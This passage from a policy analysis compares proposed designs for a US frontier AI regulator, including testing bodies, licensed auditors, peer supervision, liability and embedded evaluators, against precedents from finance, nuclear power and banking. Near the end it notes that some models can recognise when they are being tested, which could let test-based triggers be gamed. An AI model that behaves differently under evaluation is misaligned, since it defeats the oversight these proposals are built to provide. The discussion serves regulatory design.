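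These polls are limited evidence of how politicians will behave. Pew and Gallup conducted them before the incidents and interventions of 2026, which may have changed people's minds. The Gallup question mentioned slower development but not lost jobs or a Chinese lead, and the majority might have been smaller if it had. If Besley and Coate are right about appointed regulators, a president could also ignore the majority on AI and still win an election on the economy.

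Trust in government regulation also depends on who is in power. In March 2025, two months after Trump returned to office, Pew asked 3,605 US adults whether they trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively. Forty-four percent did and 47 percent did not. Fifty-four percent of Republicans trusted it to do so, compared with 36 percent of Democrats. If a president can dismiss the head of an AI regulator at will, many people may start or stop trusting the regulator whenever the presidency changes parties, even if its tests stay the same.

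## Proposed regulators compared with the evidence

Most Americans want independent experts to test AI models, but many expect little from either companies or the government. Anyone designing a regulator therefore has to decide who those experts would work for. By December 2026 the leading developers and several legal scholars had published answers, which differ mainly in how much they rely on officials, industry money and the courts.

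### What the developers propose

In June, Amodei proposed regulating frontier models much as the FAA regulates airliners. Qualified outsiders would test the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The testers could work for a government agency or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. If they found an unacceptable risk, the government could block the model's release.

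The framework that Anthropic published with Amodei's essay covers only models trained with more than 10^25 operations, the same threshold as the European Union's. It applies only to companies that earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research and development. Fines would depend on worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations, so a large company would find them harder to ignore than New York's fixed maximum.

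Amodei went further in his November proposals. According to Stanton (2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*), he wants companies to assess risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine the models, and every frontier developer would have to host embedded evaluators. A speed limit would stop AI from improving itself without human involvement, and other rules would moderate the pace of the whole industry. The government could block training and internal use as well as release, but only through a defined process meant to prevent arbitrary decisions.

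One possible speed limit is a waiting period before a much more capable model may help build its successors. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, report a proposed wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic already makes its own models wait, but only for 14 days. The difference suggests how much more caution one company would accept under a common rule than it adopts alone.

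In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis proposes a body modelled on FINRA, the brokerage watchdog. Developers would provide most of the money, because the body would need top engineers and a lot of computing power. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Companies would at first volunteer their frontier models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the review had proved effective, models would have to pass it before being sold in the United States. The body would update its tests, perhaps every quarter, and could coordinate a slowdown if the danger became serious enough.

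Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* proposes a similar but weaker body, a frontier AI regulatory organisation (FARO), and cites FINRA and the body that sets reliability standards for the electricity grid as precedents. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers would certify their own models to FARO before a major release. Auditors would at first check mainly whether a company had followed its own stated process, so a company with a poor process could pass.

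OpenAI's position changed during the year. In June its chief executive, Sam Altman, urged Congress to fund testing by the Commerce Department and not to require approval before release (Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*). By September the company wanted compulsory national rules that included evaluation "gates" before release (Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). OpenAI would make CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, the government's main tester, but Pielemeier and colleagues found that the company's policy agenda did not address whether CAISI could stop a release.

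On November 30, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. VandeHei and Allen report that developers would have to prove that their safeguards work before crossing each threshold. Someone would have to measure how far a model's abilities exceeded people's and decide how much proof was enough.

CAISI's recent history does not suggest that it is ready for this role. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, reports that CAISI's director resigned in July after about three months. The administration had replaced its original choice for the job because he had once worked for Anthropic. Rejecting former employees of AI developers avoids one conflict of interest but also excludes many of the people who know how to test a frontier model.

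Meta opposes review before release and argues that the United States could lose its lead if a release were delayed by even a month. It would instead give the government partly trained models, and staff to help examine them, while training continues. Officials would see a model earlier than under Hassabis's plan, but they could not stop its release.

### Standard-setters and licensed verifiers

Gadinis wants an independent board to write the standard that developers must meet, and auditors to verify compliance. His precedent is accounting, where the profession's own bodies set up a committee in 1973 to write international standards. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) refused to recognise its rules unless the committee became more independent. Since 2001 a board has written the standards. Its members work full time, have given up their jobs at firms, and draw salaries from a foundation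 they don't control. A group of securities regulators can veto appointments but has no other power over the board. More than 140 jurisdictions require its standards.

This board's independence was seriously tested in October 2008, when European leaders wanted to let banks avoid reporting some losses at market prices. The board changed its rules within days, without its usual consultation. Its American counterpart relaxed a similar rule in April 2009, three weeks after members of Congress attacked its chairman at a hearing. No president could dismiss either board, but governments could threaten to stop using their standards. An AI standard-setter could expect the same pressure if its rules delayed an important model.

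Accounting also shows why Gadinis's auditors would need supervision. Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron but earned more from selling it other services than from the audit. After Enron collapsed in 2001, Congress created a separate board to inspect the auditors of listed companies.

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a market for regulation in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would decide what results it wanted and license private regulators to achieve them. Each developer would have to hire a licensed regulator. Competition would reward regulators that found better or cheaper methods, and the government could withdraw the licence of any that let its clients cause harm.

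The weakness is that developers would choose their regulator, as New York drivers choose who tests their cars. The threat of losing its licence works well on a regulator only if failures are common enough to expose leniency. A private regulator that approved dangerous models might keep its licence for years because none of them had yet caused a catastrophe.

Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) would make private certification optional and protect certified developers from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Amodei disagrees and thinks that complying with AI legislation should not protect a company from liability. Mowshowitz quotes him with approval in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). Legal protection gives developers a reason to volunteer for certification, but it also removes a reason to be safer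 than the certificate requires. A government that made certification compulsory would not need to offer the protection.

### Supervision by rivals

VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule*, describe the White House arrangement as companies regulating themselves "and potentially each other". Rivals have the expertise that officials lack, and a scandal at one company can hurt them all.

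The best precedent is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American utilities founded in 1979 after the Three Mile Island accident. Teams that include staff from other utilities inspect each plant, and the institute privately shares its grades with the industry's chief executives. For years it criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. A harsh letter from the institute then contributed to the departure of the owner's top executives. Joseph Rees, who studied the institute in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), concluded that its influence depended on the NRC's backing.

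The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme had no such regulator enforcing its code. In 2000 Andrew King and Michael Lenox found that its members were improving their environmental performance more slowly than companies outside it.

AI developers would find mutual inspection harder than utilities did. Most utilities had local monopolies, so they lost little by showing each other their methods. AI developers compete for the same customers, and antitrust law may prevent them from agreeing to slow down. Amodei acknowledges that, for this reason, some kinds of coordination would need government support.

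### Lawsuits and compulsory insurance

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argued in 2024 that developers should have to pay for the harm their systems cause, even if nobody can prove carelessness, and should have to carry insurance. Because no company could pay for a catastrophe, he would let courts award extra damages after smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse.

The earlier example of two racing firms shows why this might help. A disaster had a 2 percent chance of happening, and liability deterred a firm from going fast only if the firm could pay more than 1,900 afterward. Suppose going fast also carried a 20 percent chance of a small accident. Damages of just over 190 for each small accident would then be enough to deter a firm, and a firm is far more likely to have that much money. But a court would have to judge how close each accident came to a catastrophe, which takes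 much the same expertise as regulating.

Insurers would need that expertise too, and they have few past losses to learn from. Private insurers faced the same problem with nuclear reactors in the 1950s and offered only $60 million of cover per accident, so the government had to insure reactors too.

### Five questions for each design

The table compares the designs in their fullest form. Some answers are inferences from the precedent that the author chose.

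| Design | Who pays | Who appoints and removes | What it may see | What it can stop | How its rules change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's agency | Taxpayers, and probably developers if testers are private | The president | Models, risk assessments and, through embedded evaluators, daily work | Release, training and internal use | Officials revise tests within limits set by Congress |
| Hassabis's standards body | Mostly developers | Undecided, though the board would include independent experts | Models up to 30 days before release | Nothing at first, later any US release | The body updates its tests, perhaps quarterly |
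| OpenAI's expanded CAISI | Taxpayers | The administration | Models sent for testing | Undecided | Officials revise the tests |
| Gadinis's standard-setter | Probably industry, through a foundation | The foundation, with regulators able to veto | Whatever auditors need to check the standard | Nothing directly | A full-time board votes |
| Hadfield and Clark's licensed regulators | Developers | Government grants licences, developers choose | Whatever the licence guarantees | Whatever the licence allows | Each regulator changes its methods, government changes the goals |
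| Supervision by rivals | Developers | Developers | Whatever rivals agree to show | Only what members will enforce | Members agree |
| Liability with insurance | Developers | Courts and insurers are already separate | Company records, through insurers' demands and court orders | Activities that no insurer will cover | Court rulings and new policy terms |

Only Amodei's plan clearly covers dangers that arise before release, but it also gives the most power to people the president can dismiss. The designs that limit the president's control give developers more influence or have no direct power to stop anything.

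### Companies or models

Ball and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan argued in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that laws should apply to certain companies instead of certain models. They suggested covering developers that spend, for example, $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Much of the danger depends on how a company behaves, including how it guards its weights and uses models internally, which a rule about one finished model wouldn't cover.

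A spending threshold is easy to check from a company's accounts and exempts startups, but it would miss a small company that built a dangerous model cheaply. Hassabis's test scores would identify that model, but only after someone had built it. Anthropic's framework applies only when both the training run and the company are large, so a cheap model from a small developer would meet neither condition.

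VandeHei and Allen quote David Sacks, the presidential adviser, calling Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because small developers could not afford the fixed costs. The thresholds in Anthropic's framework largely address that objection, but they leave out small models, which worry some safety advocates. Kahn reports that Sacks had earlier seen merit in Hassabis's proposal and thought it better than direct government regulation.

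### When the inspected company pays

Most of these designs depend at least partly on industry money. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy compare this to bond issuers paying the agencies that rate their bonds. Nguyen and Tabassi have both held senior AI posts in the US government.

Rating agencies originally sold their ratings to investors. Moody's started charging the companies that issued bonds in 1970, and Standard & Poor's did the same in 1974. In 2012, Xuefeng Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Moody's gave higher ratings while it was the only one charging issuers. After Standard & Poor's started charging them too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The agencies weren't randomly assigned to charge issuers, but the timing is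 hard to explain unless charging them led to higher ratings.

The consequences became much worse when banks began selling complicated securities based on mortgages. The official US inquiry into the financial crisis found that in 2006 Moody's gave its top rating to 30 mortgage-related securities every working day. Moody's later downgraded 83 percent of the mortgage securities that received its top rating that year. Fees were one cause, and another was that the agencies' models badly underestimated the chance of a national fall in house prices. An AI evaluator could likewise be too friendly to the companies it evaluates and also misjudge the risks.

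More competition did not make credit ratings more accurate. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found in 2011 that as a third agency, Fitch, won more business, the older agencies' ratings rose and became worse at predicting default. In 2010 the US Senate voted to have a public board choose the agency for each new security of this kind. The final law only required the SEC to study the idea, and the SEC never adopted it. Anthropic's framework would apply the idea to AI by assigning assessors at random, according to Pielemeier and colleagues. The trial in Gujarat suggests this could work, at least when someone also checks the assessors' findings.

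### FINRA's record

FINRA takes industry money but avoids the worst feature of the ratings market, where companies can take their fees to a more lenient agency. Nearly every American brokerage that deals with the public must belong to FINRA, so a firm that dislikes an inspection cannot switch to another inspector. The SEC approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties. Public members must outnumber industry members on FINRA's board, although the Council on Foreign Relations experts warn that public members can develop conflicts of interest over time.

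Critics still find FINRA lenient. Kahn cites Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, who thinks its fines are so low that some large firms would rather pay them than pay for compliance. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted" but labeled none in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises on securities lawsuits, identified at least 13 firms that it thought deserved the label. SLCG's business may incline it to find bad brokers, but it worked from public records that others can check.

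FINRA bars or suspends hundreds of people every year, and it publishes brokers' disciplinary histories. In a 2019 study of those histories, Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru found that about half of the financial advisers who committed misconduct lost their jobs, but 44 percent of those who lost their jobs found work at another firm in the industry within a year. FINRA therefore seems better at revealing misconduct than at removing the people responsible.

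An AI version of FINRA would have two further handicaps. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so it can withstand the loss of any one of them. If six developers funded an AI body equally and membership was voluntary, each could threaten to withdraw a sixth of its budget. The courts may also limit what a private body can do by itself. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a brokerage before the SEC had reviewed the decision. A private AI body might likewise need a government agency's agreement before it could stop a model's release.

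### Putting evaluators inside companies

The Council on Foreign Relations experts point out that a company currently decides, for each release, what an outside tester may see. A law requiring embedded evaluators would end that discretion. It would also help with the shortage of talent, because evaluators who worked inside a company every day would learn things that visitors could not.

Amodei's precedent is banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees, and there is encouraging evidence for close supervision there. Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser found in 2020 that American banks that received more attention from supervisors made safer loans, without growing more slowly or earning less. They compared similar banks that got different amounts of attention because they ranked differently by size within their Federal Reserve districts.

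Supervisors can also see a problem and fail to act. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks. Supervisors can also become too deferential to the banks they oversee. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York ordered a review in 2009 that found this problem among its own staff.

A second set of examiners with a different employer might reveal such deference. Many American banks alternate between state and federal examiners on a fixed schedule. Sumit Agarwal and colleagues found in 2014 that federal examiners downgraded the same banks almost twice as often as state examiners did. A law on embedded evaluators could give each developer two teams, one from a federal agency and one from a state or an independent group. It should also specify who pays the evaluators and guarantee their right to report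 outside the company. Otherwise they would depend on the developer's goodwill, as METR did when it investigated OpenAI.

Deep access also creates a security risk, because a body that held unreleased models from every leading developer would be one of the world's most attractive targets for spies. Evaluators could avoid collecting the models in one place by working on the developers' own computers.

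### A new danger ten days before launch

Suppose a developer's engineers discover, ten days before launch, that a model can take control of hospital networks. Earlier tests had missed this.

Under Amodei's November plan, an embedded evaluator could learn of the discovery the same day and tell the agency. The agency might spend several days having its own testers repeat the result. It would then decide whether to block the launch.

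Whether ten days is enough would depend on the process Congress wrote. If officials could suspend the launch first and hear the company's objections afterwards, they would have plenty of time. The FAA can already issue emergency orders of this kind, and it grounded the 737 MAX three days after the second crash. If the hearing had to come first, the company could release the model before the hearing ended. Anthropic's leaked October draft would have required a court order, which a judge can grant within days only if officials already have their evidence ready.

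Under Hassabis's plan, companies would share models "up to" 30 days before release, so the standards body might have had the model for 20 days or might not have received it yet. If it had the model, its tests could easily have missed the new ability too. Hassabis asks developers to work with the body on serious problems found after release, but his plan doesn't require them to report those found before. In the voluntary stage, the company could keep the discovery to itself, and it would make the final decision even if the body found out.

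In the compulsory stage, the body could refuse to pass the model if its rules let it consider dangers not covered by its current tests. If the model had already passed, the body would also need the power to reopen the case. Congress could solve both problems by making a pass lapse whenever the developer finds a serious new danger and requiring the developer to report the finding within a day.

Suppose the engineers had been using the model internally for a month. Hassabis's review covers release to the American market, so the company could keep using the model even if the body refused to pass it. Amodei's agency could order the company to stop. This difference matters because the Hugging Face break-in also began with internal use.

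The White House could influence the outcome under either plan. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president could dismiss the head of Amodei's agency. If the SEC supervised Hassabis's body, as the administration was reportedly considering, the president could probably dismiss the SEC's commissioners too.

### Separate funding

The Council on Foreign Relations experts want to protect a standards body from its funders by splitting its work. Only funders outside the industry would pay for defining "safe" and "tested". Developers could pay for shared testing equipment, and evaluation would have its own structure and budget.

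This remedy has better evidence behind it than expiry dates or automatic triggers. The Gujarat trial and the comparison of bond ratings suggest that inspectors report differently when the party they inspect no longer chooses and pays them. But separate funding does not protect a body from politicians. The American accounting board has received part of its funding from a compulsory fee on listed companies since 2002, and it still gave way to Congress in 2009.

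### Expiry dates

Laws that expire unless lawmakers renew them are meant to prevent outdated rules from lasting forever, but the results are mixed. The 1957 law providing government insurance for reactors was supposed to last ten years. Congress has repeatedly renewed it, most recently in 2024 for 40 years.

The drug fee law has worked better. It expires every five years, and neither the FDA nor the companies want to lose the fees and deadlines, so Congress has always renewed it and often improves it when it does. The 2007 renewal, passed after the Vioxx withdrawal, gave the FDA new power to order safety studies of drugs already on sale. However, drug companies help to negotiate each renewal, which gives them a regular opportunity to influence the rules.

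An expiry date therefore seems most useful when the regulated industry wants the law to continue. If developers disliked an AI law, they could end it just by persuading Congress not to renew it. Congress could give them a reason to want renewal by including something they value, such as a limited override of state laws, that expires on the same day as the safety rules.

### Triggers for stricter rules

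Several plans would start with light requirements and tighten them later. Hassabis would make his review compulsory once it was "shown to be effective and robust", but he does not say who would decide that. According to Kahn, Yoshua Bengio has objected that such a plan needs a clear roadmap from voluntary to compulsory rules.

One of the precedents Google cites supports Bengio's position. American electricity companies set up a body in 1968 to write voluntary reliability standards. In 2003 a blackout cut off power to about 50 million people, and Congress responded in 2005 with a law that led to compulsory standards. These took effect in 2007, 39 years after the body was set up.

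With a trigger written into the law, regulation would not have to wait for a disaster to persuade Congress. Banking regulators have used such triggers since a 1991 law required them to take specific steps when a bank's capital fell below set levels. Congress passed that law because officials had let failing banks stay open in the hope that they would recover. In 2011 the Government Accountability Office found that the triggers had not prevented large losses in the financial crisis, because a bank's capital often falls only after other signs of trouble have appeared.

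An AI trigger based on past harm could come too late for the same reason. One based on test scores would come earlier, but it would give developers a reason to avoid high scores, and some models can recognise when they are being tested. A fixed date is harder to manipulate, though it might arrive before the tests are good enough or after a dangerous model has been released. Congress could combine the two approaches by requiring the review on a set date, or sooner if any developer's model reached a specified level of danger.
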